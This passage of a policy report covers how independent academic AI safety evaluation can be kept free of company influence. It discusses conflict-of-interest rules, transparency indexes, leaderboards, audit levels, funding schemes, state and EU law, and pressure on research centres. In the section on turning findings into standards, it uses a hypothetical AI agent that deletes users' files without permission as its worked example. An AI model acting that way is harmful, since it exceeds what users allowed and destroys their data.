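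Researchers could still run a similar comparison for AI safety by collecting tests of the same models by teams with and without ties to the developer, removing the authors' names, and asking independent readers to judge how favourable each conclusion was. They would need to check for ties themselves, because authors in the social media study often failed to declare them.

### A professor with several roles

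Zico Kolter's public roles show how quickly one expert's ties can overlap. He was head of the Machine Learning Department at Carnegie Mellon University when OpenAI announced in August 2024 that he was joining its board. The next month he became chair of the board's Safety and Security Committee, which can delay a model's release until the company deals with the committee's safety concerns. In July 2025 UK AISI named him to the expert advisory board for its Alignment Project, and in February 2026 OpenAI became one of the project's funders.

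There is no evidence that any of these roles has biased his judgement. Each organisation also has a reason to appoint him, since a safety committee is stronger with outside experts and a public research programme benefits from advisers who know how a frontier company works.

The roles still raise practical questions. As a board member, Kolter may learn facts about OpenAI's models that he cannot share with his department or with UK AISI. Applicants to the Alignment Project may include researchers at Carnegie Mellon, and some applicants may propose to study models made by OpenAI or its competitors. OpenAI was not yet a funder when UK AISI chose the first projects, so a rule on ties to funders alone would not have covered his OpenAI role in that round, but a rule that included ties to the companies under study would have.

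All of these roles are public, so disclosure has worked as intended, but the public cannot see how each body handles the overlap. A list of who withdrew from which Alignment Project decisions would help, and Carnegie Mellon could disclose who supervises any departmental research on OpenAI's models.

### What existing rules require and miss

Universities, funders, journals and conferences all have rules on outside ties, and each rule covers only part of the problem.

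| Rule | What it requires | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford's consulting policy | Full-time professors may consult for up to 13 days each academic quarter | How much the company pays |
| Limits on leave at many universities | Professors must return after two or three years | Part-time company jobs with no end date |
| US rule for federally funded health research | Researchers report pay and shares worth more than $5,000 from a listed company, or any shares in an unlisted one, to their university | Expected jobs, and most research without health funding |
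| *Nature*, *PNAS* and *Science* | Authors declare ties from the past three, four and five years respectively | Older ties, and authors who leave them out |
| NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference | Authors declare funding and competing interests in the final paper | Reviewers decide before they see the statement |
| ACL, the main language-processing association | No compulsory statement from authors in its code of ethics, as of early 2025 | Every tie that affiliations do not show |

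Disclosure takes little effort and lets readers take an author's company ties into account. Bosten and Kleinberg suggest adding a simple statement or checkbox to the ACL submission form. But a checkbox depends on authors remembering their ties and thinking them relevant. Bak-Coleman and colleagues (2025) found several authors who named a company as a funder and still declared no competing interests. A specific statement works better because it is easier to check. For example, authors could state that they have had no funding from, job with or joint project with any AI developer in the past five years.

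Companies could also report what they pay. American drug and device makers must list their payments to doctors in a public database, so anyone can compare a doctor's statement with the company's. AI developers have no similar duty to disclose payments to professors. A centre can provide part of this information itself by publishing a register of its staff's company ties that gives the company, type of work, dates and a range for the amount paid.

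Mohamed Abdalla thinks disclosing conflicts of interest is not enough. He told the Future of Life Institute that computer scientists seem unusual in believing that a declared conflict is harmless. He would move AI ethics into a separate department whose members could have no relationship with the companies. This would remove current ties but not past ones. If the department excluded everyone who had ever had a tie, only one of the 33 AI ethics professors with known histories would qualify.

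A reporting threshold means a centre doesn't have to investigate small gifts such as meals. A threshold in dollars works badly for shares in a young company, which may be worth little when a researcher receives them and a great deal by the time the study comes out. The American health rule avoids this problem by requiring researchers to report any shares in an unlisted company. A centre that studies AI developers should do the same, and should count API credits and paid travel towards its threshold as well as cash. Professors can also own shares in companies that grew out of their own research, as the Berkeley team behind the Chatbot Arena leaderboard did when it founded a company.

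**Recusal** means stepping aside from a decision. In the social media study, nearly all of the most published authors had ties, but the researchers found none for 79 per cent of authors overall. An editor could therefore find independent reviewers by looking beyond the most famous names. People often object that the field is too small for recusal because anyone who knows enough to judge a proposal will have a tie, but the study suggests that this is only partly true. Recusal does not address the studies that people with ties never proposed.

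**Limits on consulting days** mainly protect students and teaching. Samsa (2020) calls the problem they address "conflict of commitment", in which outside work takes so much time, or pays so much, that it may divide a person's loyalty. A limit on days covers only the time. At the company salary that Stanford HAI reported, a professor who consulted for one day a week would earn:

$335,000 × 0.2 = $67,000

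A professor with an average salary of $113,000 could earn 37 per cent of their total income from consulting without exceeding the usual limit on days. A centre should also limit consulting income, at least for staff who assess the company that pays them.

**Cooling-off periods** keep people away from a company's affairs for a time after they leave it. American federal employees generally cannot work on matters involving a former employer for a year after leaving it, unless their agency gives permission. They must also step aside from matters affecting a company while they are seeking a job there. A centre could copy both rules. The job-seeking rule is probably more useful, because many junior researchers have never worked for a company but hope to. But it starts only when someone applies, and a student may have been planning to apply for years.

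The university and the company should agree on publication rights in the contract before any work begins. A company can reasonably ask for a few weeks to check a draft for trade secrets or details that would help an attacker, but it should have no right to change conclusions or delay publication indefinitely. The centre should also read each professor's employment contract with the company, because a secrecy clause there could cancel out the rights the university negotiated.

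Strong publication rights do not help if the company controls the conditions of the study. When academics worked with Meta on the 2020 American election, they registered their plans in advance to guarantee openness. Bak-Coleman and colleagues recount that Meta had introduced 63 temporary measures against harmful content, which reduced that content during the study period. Reviewers did not know about the measures when they assessed the affected paper. An AI developer could similarly change a filter during a university's test, so the contract should require the company to log such changes and share the log.

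**Blinded review** hides authors' names from reviewers, so a famous laboratory gets less of an advantage. It also hides the authors' conflicts of interest. NeurIPS could fix this by telling reviewers when a paper has ties to the developer of a model it tests, without naming the authors. A centre can also blind its own tests. If graders score answers labelled only A, B and C, a grader who hopes to work for one developer cannot easily favour its model, although some models have a recognisable style.

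None of these rules works well if only one university adopts it. Abdalla told Williams that whoever acts first is likely to suffer, because they lose the money. He proposed a central body to manage company funding for leading universities, though he doubted it would happen. Such a body could separate grants from the companies that pay for them, but professors could still consult privately.

### Pay, departures and the case for ties

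Pay is the main reason strict rules are hard to keep. Median pay for AI research scientists at Meta rose by almost a third between 2020 and 2023, according to ITPro Today. If a centre bans consulting without raising salaries, some of its best people may leave for the companies, and the centre would then have no influence over their ties to industry.

Few centres could match company pay. The gap between the two average salaries that Stanford HAI reported is $222,000, so closing it for ten researchers would cost about $2.2 million a year, or 44 per cent of a $5 million cash budget. Schneier, in *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”*, doubts that universities should try to close the gap, particularly if the money comes from the same billionaires who back the technology companies. He would rather support junior researchers with few resources. A centre can also offer tenure and the right to publish,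 which companies often don't.

Some staff will leave whatever a centre does, so two people should understand each study well enough to finish it, and the data and code should stay on the centre's systems. If a researcher accepts a job at a company during a study of that company's model, a colleague should repeat the main analysis before publication. This also protects the researcher, because critics would otherwise have an easy reason to dismiss the result.

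Defenders of company ties say universities would know much less without them. Patel and colleagues found that companies often face technical problems that professors have never heard of, and that joint work gives professors access to data, computers and skilled engineers. Yue (2023), who studied AI researchers with posts at both universities and companies, points out that companies can restrict research but also provide resources that help produce new knowledge. Even Bak-Coleman and colleagues, who are very critical of industry influence, oppose a complete ban on collaboration.

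This defence is strongest for research on how companies build, monitor and deploy their models, where an outsider may not know what to ask. It is much weaker for a verdict on whether a particular model is safe enough to release, because a consultant can inform the team without writing the verdict. A centre could let staff with company ties explain how a system works and correct factual errors in a draft, while colleagues without ties choose the tests and write the conclusions. It should keep the consultants' written comments so that an outside reviewer can later see what changes they requested.

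## Turning findings into safety standards

A university team with no company ties can evaluate a model fairly, but the developer can still ignore the findings. A finding becomes a safety standard only when others can repeat the test, agree on a pass mark and make developers meet it. Universities have authority over the early part of this process and mostly advise on the rest.

### From a finding to a rule

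Suppose researchers notice that an AI agent sometimes deletes users' files without permission. They first turn the observation into a repeatable test, with fixed tasks, a scoring rule and instructions that other teams can follow. Those teams then replicate the result, preferably on several companies' models. Next, somebody has to decide how many deletions count as a failure. A standards body, regulator or large buyer can then adopt the test, and somebody with legal or commercial power has to penalise developers who fail it.

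| Step | Who controls it | What a university can do |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatable test | Any competent research team | Design and publish the test on its own authority |
| Replication | Teams with access to the models | Act alone on open-weight models, but not on unreleased ones |
| Threshold | Governments, standards bodies, buyers | Calculate error rates and advise on likely harm |
| Adoption | Governments, standards bodies, buyers | Draft and advise |
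| Enforcement | Regulators, courts, buyers, insurers | Supply evidence |

Many findings never become repeatable tests. Longpre and Appel (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, write that many researchers do not report the flaws they find, or tell only one developer when several have the same problem. They propose a standard flaw report and a coordination centre that would send each report to every company affected. A university centre could use such a form in its own work without waiting for others to adopt it.

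The threshold is partly a statistical problem. Suppose a regulator passes only agents with no deletions in 300 runs, which is enough to catch an agent with a 1 per cent failure rate about 95 per cent of the time. An agent five times as safe would pass only slightly more than half the time:

0.998³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.55

The safer agent has a 45 per cent chance of failing through bad luck. If the regulator instead required 1,000 runs and allowed up to four deletions, the worse agent would pass about 3 per cent of the time and the safer one about 95 per cent. University statisticians can calculate these probabilities for any test, but they have no special authority to say whether one deletion in 100 runs is acceptable, because that depends on how much harm the public will tolerate in return for a useful product.

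Companies have mostly not defined how much risk they would accept. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 per cent, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34 per cent. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining acceptable risk, and many used words such as "severe" without a measurable condition. The study grades written commitments, so a company could behave better or worse than its score suggests.

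Vague thresholds also weaken enforcement. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a developer breaks its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues point out that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. For example, a promise to pause "as appropriate" commits a developer to very little. A university could propose measurable wording for regulators to accept or change.

### A public index

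In October 2023, researchers at Stanford, MIT and Princeton launched the Foundation Model Transparency Index, an attempt to set a standard without legal power. The index gives AI developers one point for each of 100 kinds of information they disclose. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) describes the main aim as encouraging developers to share more about how they build and deploy their models.

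| Edition | Companies scored | Average score | Highest score | Companies that prepared a report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | None, as researchers searched public sources |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | 14 of 19 contacted |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | 7 of 23 contacted |

The index works well as a repeatable test. Two researchers independently scored each of the 1,300 items in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* and agreed on 89.4 per cent of them (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025). The index can also continue if a company withdraws, because the company cannot stop researchers from reading what it has published. When Anthropic, Mistral, xAI and three other companies did not submit reports, the team wrote the reports itself.

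The averages are a poor guide to whether companies have become more open. In 2024, companies could publish new information in their reports to the index, and did so on an average of 16.6 of the 100 questions. Much of the rise in the average from 37 to 58 came from this change in procedure. In 2025 the researchers changed all but nine of the questions, so some of the fall to 41 reflects harder questions. A fair comparison would score companies' 2024 disclosures against the 2025 questions.

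Some companies became more secretive. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reports that Meta published no technical report for Llama 4, its main model at the time, and that Meta's transparency score fell from 60 to 31. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025, even though it had one of the highest overall scores.

Companies' responses show how much influence an index has. After seeing their first scores in 2025, companies corrected or added to an average of 18.9 items. This raised their scores by an average of 9.7 points, nearly a quarter of the final average. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found that 30 per cent of the companies contacted agreed to submit reports, down from 74 per cent in 2024. Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that declined. One company told the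 researchers that it did not consider itself an AI developer, and another said that its team was too busy.

Wan and colleagues noticed that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all finished in the middle of the ranking. They suggest that large companies want to avoid embarrassment but gain little from doing well. If so, an index can discourage the worst secrecy, but getting more openness from the biggest developers probably requires a law.

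The index's creators say that its first edition influenced the transparency rules of the EU AI Act and a US bill, the Foundation Model Transparency Act. Under that bill, the Federal Trade Commission would set and enforce disclosure rules. FedScoop's *Lawmakers want FTC to take on ‘black box’ AI foundation models* lists academics as one of several groups that officials would consult.

Disclosure is also only part of safety, since a company can score a point by accurately describing a bad practice. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, publishes an index that grades safety more directly. WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reports that no company got above a C+ in the summer 2026 edition, and that the evaluators accused four leading developers of weakening earlier commitments. Grading safety takes more judgement about what good practice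 is than scoring disclosure does, so a company that dislikes its grade has more to dispute.

### An expert synthesis

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February 2026, reviews the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it creates and how well safeguards work, but gives no scores. More than 100 experts, led by Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, carried out the review. More than 30 countries and international organisations backed the work and nominated people to advise the writers.

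Synthesizing research is useful between replication and adoption. A regulator who reads 20 conflicting papers may not know which to trust, whereas a synthesis explains where researchers agree and how strong the evidence is. For example, the report warns that pre-release tests do not reliably predict how a model will behave in use. A standards body that read this would be reluctant to rely on a single pass mark before release.

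The report makes no policy recommendations, which probably helps governments with very different policies to support it. Bengio's team can explain that safeguards fail under some attacks, but it leaves governments to decide what failure rate should stop a release. The project also depends on governments for its mandate and much of its support, so a centre should not treat it as a permanent institution.

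### Drafting and advising under EU law

Europe is where academics have come closest to writing binding rules. The European Commission appointed independent experts to lead drafting of the EU Code of Practice. Bengio chaired one working group and Matthias Samwald of the Medical University of Vienna another. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford, who helps lead the transparency index, was a vice-chair. Nearly 1,000 people took part, including company representatives, who also had separate workshops with the chairs.

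The chairs wrote the drafts, but the Commission and the EU's member states decided whether the final text was adequate. Companies could also refuse to sign, as Meta did, and show another way that they comply with the AI Act. The chairs therefore had more influence than ordinary advisers, though they could not impose a threshold that the Commission opposed.

The EU's AI Act creates a scientific panel whose members must be independent of AI developers. The panel can send the European Commission's AI Office a formal alert about a model that may pose a serious risk across the EU. The office then decides whether to investigate, and only the Commission can fine the developer. This gives academics on the panel an unusual right to start the enforcement process.

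The Act's rule on training data also shows how wide the gap between adoption and enforcement can be. Developers must publish a summary of their training data using the Commission's template. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) developed a way to grade these summaries for *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, a peer-reviewed study supported by Mozilla. Four of the five summaries they reviewed passed, including one from Apertus, a Swiss academic project. In March 2026 they could find no summary from OpenAI, Google or xAI.

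Small teams had shown the task was feasible, so cost is a weak excuse for large developers. But the Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models until August 2026, and models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Developing the grading method was a good use of a university's time because it gave the Commission a ready-made check before it could issue fines.

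### A benchmark that became a company

Chatbot Arena became a standard because developers and journalists chose to use it. Researchers at Berkeley opened it in 2023. A visitor types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site converts millions of votes into scores, and the difference between two scores predicts how often one model will beat the other:

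Chance that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((B's score − A's score) ÷ 400))

A model with a 100-point lead over another should win about 64 per cent of the votes between them. The scores measure what visitors like, so a flattering or confident answer can beat a more accurate one, and a high score is not evidence of safety.

In 2025 the team formed a company, LMArena, and raised $100 million. The University of California's investment office was one of the lead investors, which gave the university that had hosted the project a financial interest in it. The company could pay for staff and servers that a research grant would not have covered, but it would also need revenue, and AI developers were obvious customers.

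*The Leaderboard Illusion*, a paper from April 2025, argued that the Chatbot Arena ranking favoured large companies. It reported that Meta had privately tested 27 versions of its models before releasing Llama 4. It also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the data from users' votes, while 83 open-weight models together had received about 30 per cent. Several authors worked at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard, and others were at universities including Stanford and Princeton.

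Private testing can raise a score through luck alone. If 27 versions are equally good and each score has a random error of about 5 points, the highest score will be about 10 points too high on average. A 10-point lead means winning only about 51.4 per cent of votes, but it can change the ranking when the top models have similar scores.

The operators replied that their testing policy was public and open to all developers, that the paper contained errors, and that they published a score only for the version a company released. Part of this reply is convincing, because new votes after release would gradually remove the effect of luck, but companies would still benefit from having learned what voters like. Meta had already promoted a high score for a version of Llama 4 that was tuned for conversation and differed from the one people could download.

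A centre whose benchmark becomes popular will have to choose between limited university resources and outside investment. Before forming a company to run the benchmark, the university should settle who owns its name, its data and the right to change its rules. The university could keep all three and license the company to run the benchmark day to day, so that a later dispute with a paying developer would not put the method at risk.

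### Specialist auditors

Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, wants specialist auditors to check AI companies much as accountants check their finances. In January 2026 he launched AVERI, a non-profit that promotes such audits and studies what standards they should meet. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit gives. The levels depend on how much access the auditor has, how long the audit lasts and how freely the auditor can investigate.

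| Level | Length | What the auditor can examine | Rough cost | When it could be ready |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | One system, through black-box access, with some internal information | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already in use by January 2026 |
| 2, moderate | Several months | Several systems, internal records and staff in different departments | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
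| 3, high | Several years | Any model, process or decision, with white-box access | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Everything in level 3, plus hardware checks and surprise inspections | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

The costs are loose estimates, and the dates for levels 3 and 4 assume large investments that may not happen. A level 1 audit relies heavily on the company's own statements and is unlikely to detect deliberate deception. A level 4 audit should detect such deception even by a company with the money and motive to cheat. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier developers in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced of them.

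They mainly argue that auditors should examine the whole company. A test may correctly show that a public chatbot is safe while the company runs a riskier model internally. The company may also change a filter the day after the test, or protect its public service well but leave the model's weights easy to steal. This is a serious limitation of university research, in which academics usually test a model and not the organisation behind it.

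Universities have only a small part in this plan. The potential auditors include law firms, accounting firms, security testers, non-profits and government bodies, while research institutions are listed as possible collaborators. In *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, Brundage described a typical team to Kahn (2026) as people from auditing, cybersecurity and AI safety organisations, "plus maybe an academic".

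Cost is one good reason for this. A single level 2 audit would take at least a fifth of a $5 million centre's annual budget. An auditor also has to accept legal responsibility and deal with the same secrecy and short notice that make embedded work hard for universities. A doctoral student who spent a year on an audit might have nothing to publish.

Some of the plan's independence rules are strict. Lead auditors could not hold shares in the company they audit, and people moving between audit firms and AI companies would have to observe a cooling-off period. No single client should provide a large share of an auditor's income. Financial auditors often use a limit of 10 or 15 per cent, but Brundage and colleagues think a higher one may be needed because there are so few frontier companies. A higher limit would make auditors more dependent on each client, which the rule is meant to prevent.

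AVERI does not plan to conduct audits itself, which removes one obvious conflict of interest. By its launch, it had raised $7.5 million from Coefficient Giving and others. One donor, the AI Underwriting Company, sells AI insurance and writes standards that auditors could check companies against, so it may gain if audits become common. Current and former employees of frontier AI companies have also donated.

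Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, address the problem of auditors who depend on the companies that hire them. They would have each leading company pay 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund. For a company that spends $19 billion to $100 billion, the contribution would be:

$19 billion × 0.0005 = $9.5 million  
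$100 billion × 0.0005 = $50 million

An independent non-profit would run the fund, choose and pay the assessors, and rotate them so that none worked with one company for too long. Even the smaller contribution could pay for about nine level 2 audits at $1 million each.

If assessors were paid from a pooled fund, their next payment would not depend on a particular verdict. They could still lose funding after a finding that embarrassed the whole industry, because contributions would be voluntary and companies could leave together. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, provide the first money. A compulsory levy would protect assessors better, but it would need a law. Either kind of fund could also pay universities to develop tests, which few audit clients would pay for directly.

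### What American states require

State laws give universities little formal role in checking frontier models. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, relies mainly on developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The version the legislature passed in 2025 mentioned universities as possible developers and exempted accredited ones doing academic research. The exemption protects their own experiments but gives them no right to test a company's model.

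Two California bills from 2025 dealt more directly with outside review of AI. SB 813 proposed that the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI developers, and that certified developers receive some legal protection. The attorney general could withdraw approval from a body that lost its independence from the industry. AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors and a way for the public to report misconduct. Under either bill, academic standing alone would not qualify a university to certify or audit.

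SB 53 and the RAISE Act also leave out harms such as addiction to chatbots and emotional dependence on them, according to a comparison with the EU Code by Brundage and colleagues. Universities have an advantage in studying these harms, which the EU Code covers in part. A team that measured chatbot dependence could therefore give European officials evidence for an existing rule, but in California or New York it would have to persuade legislators to write one.

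### Whether standards can keep up

Epoch AI found that between February 2024 and June 2026 the leading AI model stayed in the lead for a median of about seven weeks. The table uses seven weeks as a rough unit to compare how long different processes take.

| Process | Time taken | Leading models in that time |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 audit | Weeks to a few months | One or two |
| 2025 Transparency Index, from choice of models to publication | About seven months | About four |
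| EU Code of Practice, from first meeting to final text | Just over nine months | About six |
| European technical standards for the AI Act | Over two years from the 2023 request | At least 15 |

Peer review adds to the delay. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* came out in May 2024 but did not appear in a journal until 2025, at least seven months later. The researchers avoided most of the harm from this delay by publishing before review. A centre can do the same with urgent findings if it labels them as unreviewed and asks an outside team to repeat the main test before publication.

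The time it takes to write a standard matters less if the standard does not name a particular model. A rule that agents must ask before deleting files can apply to new agents too. Test methods also last longer than results for a particular model, which may be out of date within weeks. But methods still need updating. After about two years, Stanford's team thought it needed to replace 55 of its 100 questions, which suggests that a centre should expect to revise a method every year or two.

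Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors name the model version and safeguards each verdict covers, and that the verdict lapse if the company changes them significantly. Auditors would review slow-changing matters, such as company governance, once or twice a year and use automatic monitoring for things that change daily. Universities could easily include a similar expiry condition in every evaluation they publish.

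Automation can also speed up the work. For the 2025 index, Wan and colleagues built an AI agent to search for information on the six companies that had not submitted reports. On average it found more than the researchers had on 13 items per company and less on 8. People still had to check its results, because it often retrieved material that only looked relevant. Another reason to check them is that the agent ran on Claude, which is made by Anthropic, one of the six companies.

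### Methods at universities, tests elsewhere

Given these differences in speed and cost, universities could design and revise tests and publish the evidence behind them, while auditors and government institutes run the tests on new models. Universities could do most of their part without a company's permission, and auditors would get methods that their clients had not chosen.

Because universities work mostly on open-weight models, they risk knowing too little about the systems their tests are for. Auditors should therefore have to send their results, including failed tests and unexpected behaviour, back to the university with trade secrets removed. The university would also need to keep some test questions private so that they stay out of training data.

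A university could check the auditors as well. If an auditor had misreported one result in ten, repeating 30 results chosen at random would include at least one of the false ones about 96 per cent of the time:

1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.96

This works only if the university can use the same model version and the result does not vary much by chance. Without that access, the university can give several auditors an open-weight model with a planted fault and publish how many find it. An auditor that misses an obvious fault would then have to explain the miss to its clients and to regulators.

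Somebody would have to pay for this maintenance, and most funders would rather fund a new discovery. If auditors paid licence fees, the university would have a reason to keep them happy, perhaps by making the tests cheaper and easier to pass. A multi-year government contract or a share of a pooled fund would avoid that problem, so long as the funder had no power to approve changes to the tests.

Universities should still run some tests themselves, particularly on subjects that auditors are neither legally required nor paid to cover, because those subjects might otherwise go untested.

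## Testing a centre's independence

A centre that designs tests for others, and runs some itself, will eventually publish something that a powerful party dislikes. Its contracts may promise independence, but nobody knows whether the promise will hold until somebody objects. An outsider can still judge the centre in advance by asking who could object, what they could take away and which studies would continue without it. Recent disputes involving a company, a donor, a host university and a government give some idea of what to expect. Only one involves an institute that studied AI safety, and most of the others concern research on social media.

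### When a company objects

In 2020 Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy of New York University released Ad Observer, a browser extension for studying political advertising on Facebook. Volunteers who installed it sent the researchers copies of the advertisements they saw and Facebook's explanations for showing them. That October, Facebook told the researchers to stop. They refused, and in August 2021 the company suspended their accounts. They also lost access to CrowdTangle, Facebook's tool for tracking popular posts.

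Facebook said that the extension broke its terms by collecting data automatically, including data about people who had never installed it. It said it was following a privacy programme that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had ordered. The researchers replied that the extension collected nothing about volunteers' friends, and that the other people were advertisers whose names were already public. Two days after the suspension, Samuel Levine of the FTC wrote to Mark Zuckerberg that the order allowed exceptions for good-faith research. Facebook had some reason for caution, because the data in its Cambridge Analytica scandal had come from an academic's app, but Levine's letter removed its best legal argument.

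Suspending the accounts did not disable an extension that ran in volunteers' browsers, so part of the study could continue. A team studying dependence on chatbots could likewise collect conversations from volunteers' own devices, so that it would lose less if the developer suspended its account.

A company may limit researchers' independence without ever objecting to their work, because it controls their access to its data. For the studies of the 2020 American election, Meta (formerly Facebook) worked with 17 outside academics, who took no money from the company and had the final say over their papers. Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, the project's independent rapporteur, wrote in *Science* in 2023 that the research was rigorous, but he called the arrangement "independence by permission" and advised against copying it. Only Meta's staff could handle the raw data, and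 the academics did not always know enough about the company's systems to ask for what they needed.

Meta argued that these limits protected users' privacy and that the academics' control over the papers prevented interference. Both points are fair, but neither helps with questions the academics did not know to ask. Evaluators embedded in AI companies are in much the same position, so Wagner's verdict probably applies to them too.

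### When a donor may have objected

Joan Donovan led a project on media manipulation at the Harvard Kennedy School. In December 2023 she sent a complaint to the US Department of Education and the Massachusetts attorney general, alleging that Harvard had restricted and then ended her project to protect its relationship with people linked to Meta. According to Donovan, the dispute began in October 2021, when a former Facebook executive challenged her work at a meeting of the dean's advisers. In December 2021 the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, the philanthropy of Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan, announced $500 million for a new Harvard institute on natural and artificial intelligence.

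Harvard called the allegations false. It said its rules require a faculty member to lead every research project, that Donovan was on the staff but not the faculty, and that it had looked for a professor to take over. It also said it had offered her part-time teaching, which she declined. The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative denied any part in her departure. In 2024 the *Chronicle of Higher Education* published an investigation that cast doubt on parts of her account. No published document shows a donor asking Harvard to end the project, and the timing fits both versions.

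Even in Harvard's version, Donovan could not keep the project going without a faculty post, although she had raised millions of dollars from outside funders. A centre's director should therefore have tenure, or the university should agree in writing that the centre can continue under a leader without tenure.

The disputed gift also went to a different part of Harvard, so an outsider who read only the accounts of Donovan's project would have missed it. Her research was mainly about social media, but the concern also applies to AI, because the same technology fortunes fund AI institutes and come from companies that build AI models.

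### When the host university closes the centre

Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) is the case closest to AI safety. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005 to study threats to humanity's future, including advanced AI. According to the institute, Oxford's philosophy faculty froze FHI's hiring and fundraising from 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining staff's contracts. FHI closed on 16 April 2024.

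Oxford gave no detailed reason for the closure, saying only that it regularly reviews how best to organise research and that others at the university would probably continue the institute's work. The freeze had started more than two years before Bostrom apologised, in January 2023, for a racist email from the 1990s, so the email cannot explain the freeze, though some people connect it with the closure. Anders Sandberg, a senior researcher at FHI, admitted in its final report that the institute had put too little effort into its relationship with the faculty.

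Oxford's closure of the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) matters because FHI had millions of pounds from Open Philanthropy but could not use outside money to hire people once the faculty had said no. There is no evidence that Oxford closed it because of a particular finding. FHI's AI governance team had left in 2021 to form a separate non-profit, now called GovAI, which survived. A new centre could ask its university to promise a year's notice before any closure and to let researchers take their grants elsewhere.

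### When a government objects

The Stanford Internet Observatory studied false claims about the 2020 election and Covid-19 vaccines, and its partnerships reported some of them to social media companies. Republicans in the House of Representatives, led by Jim Jordan, said this helped the government censor lawful speech. They subpoenaed Stanford's records in 2023, and private groups sued. The researchers replied that they had studied public posts and that the companies had decided for themselves what to remove.

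In June 2024 the newsletter Platformer reported that Stanford was winding the observatory down. Its founding director had left, the university had not renewed its research manager's contract, and legal costs had reached millions of dollars. Stanford denied dismantling it because of outside pressure. It said the founding grants were running out and work on child safety would continue under new leadership. Outside pressure and a lack of funding may both have contributed, because few funders want to support a team that is being investigated.

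The observatory did some work on AI. In 2023 it found images of child abuse in LAION-5B, a dataset that developers had used to train image generators. But the political attack on the observatory was about speech on social media. The AI centres most open to a similar attack are those that report their findings privately to companies or officials, because critics can describe such contact as collusion. Publishing a log of these reports would make that charge easier to answer.

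A government can also stop funding a university. In April 2025 the Trump administration froze more than $2 billion in research grants to Harvard after the university rejected demands about its hiring, admissions and governance. Officials said Harvard had tolerated antisemitism, while Harvard said the demands violated its constitutional rights. Federal judge Allison Burroughs ruled for Harvard in September 2025, and the government appealed. Few of the frozen grants concerned AI, and most had nothing to do with the dispute, so a safety centre could likewise lose funding over a dispute it had no part in.

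The ruling came 142 days after the freeze. A centre that gets $1.25 million a year from the government, like the one in the worked budget, would have needed a reserve of about:

$1.25 million × 142 ÷ 365 = $486,000

### The centre at Binghamton

On 10 November 2026, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, launched the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research at Binghamton University, part of the State University of New York (SUNY). The centre will evaluate the safety, security and operation of the most advanced AI models and develop standards for assessing them, according to *New York launches AI safety research center at Binghamton University* (2026). Its other subjects include hardware security, biosecurity and formal verification (proving mathematically that a system meets its specification). It will also train researchers and study how AI can help science.

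The plan has grown since January, when the Office of Governor Hochul's *Governor Hochul Launches the Nation’s First Independent AI Research Center* (2026) emphasised technical research and uses of AI in public services. The announcement called the centre the first independent AI research centre at an American public university, which is doubtful because Berkeley is also public and has had CHAI since 2016.

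#### Staff and appointments

More than 80 scientists will contribute while staying at their own universities. Interim co-director Greg Morrisett is also dean of Cornell Tech, and his fellow interim co-director, Jeannette Wing, is also Columbia University's executive vice-president for research. SUNY and Binghamton began a national search for leaders in January, but ten months later the centre still had only interim ones. Binghamton University's *Frequently Asked Questions about the Center for AI Responsibility and Research*, which dates from before the launch, does not explain who appoints the director or can dismiss them.

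#### Money

The private money is a $30 million gift from donors led by Tom Secunda, a Binghamton graduate who co-founded the financial data company Bloomberg LP. Binghamton University explains that it will pay for the centre's leadership, faculty researchers and research. It cannot pay 80 scientists for long. At the average computer science professor's salary of $113,000, they would cost:

80 × $113,000 = $9.04 million a year

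The gift would run out in just over three years, even if the centre spent none of it on research. Most of the scientists will therefore presumably stay on their universities' payrolls, and the centre will depend on those universities too.

The state's share is less clear. In January the governor's office announced a $25 million capital investment from SUNY. Binghamton University described the same sum as "proposed" and said the centre would use temporary premises while the university sought state money for a permanent building. The November launch report lists the $25 million from SUNY, plus an unspecified amount of state operating and capital support. Until the state publishes that amount, outsiders cannot work out how much of the centre's annual budget depends on the gift.

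#### Compute

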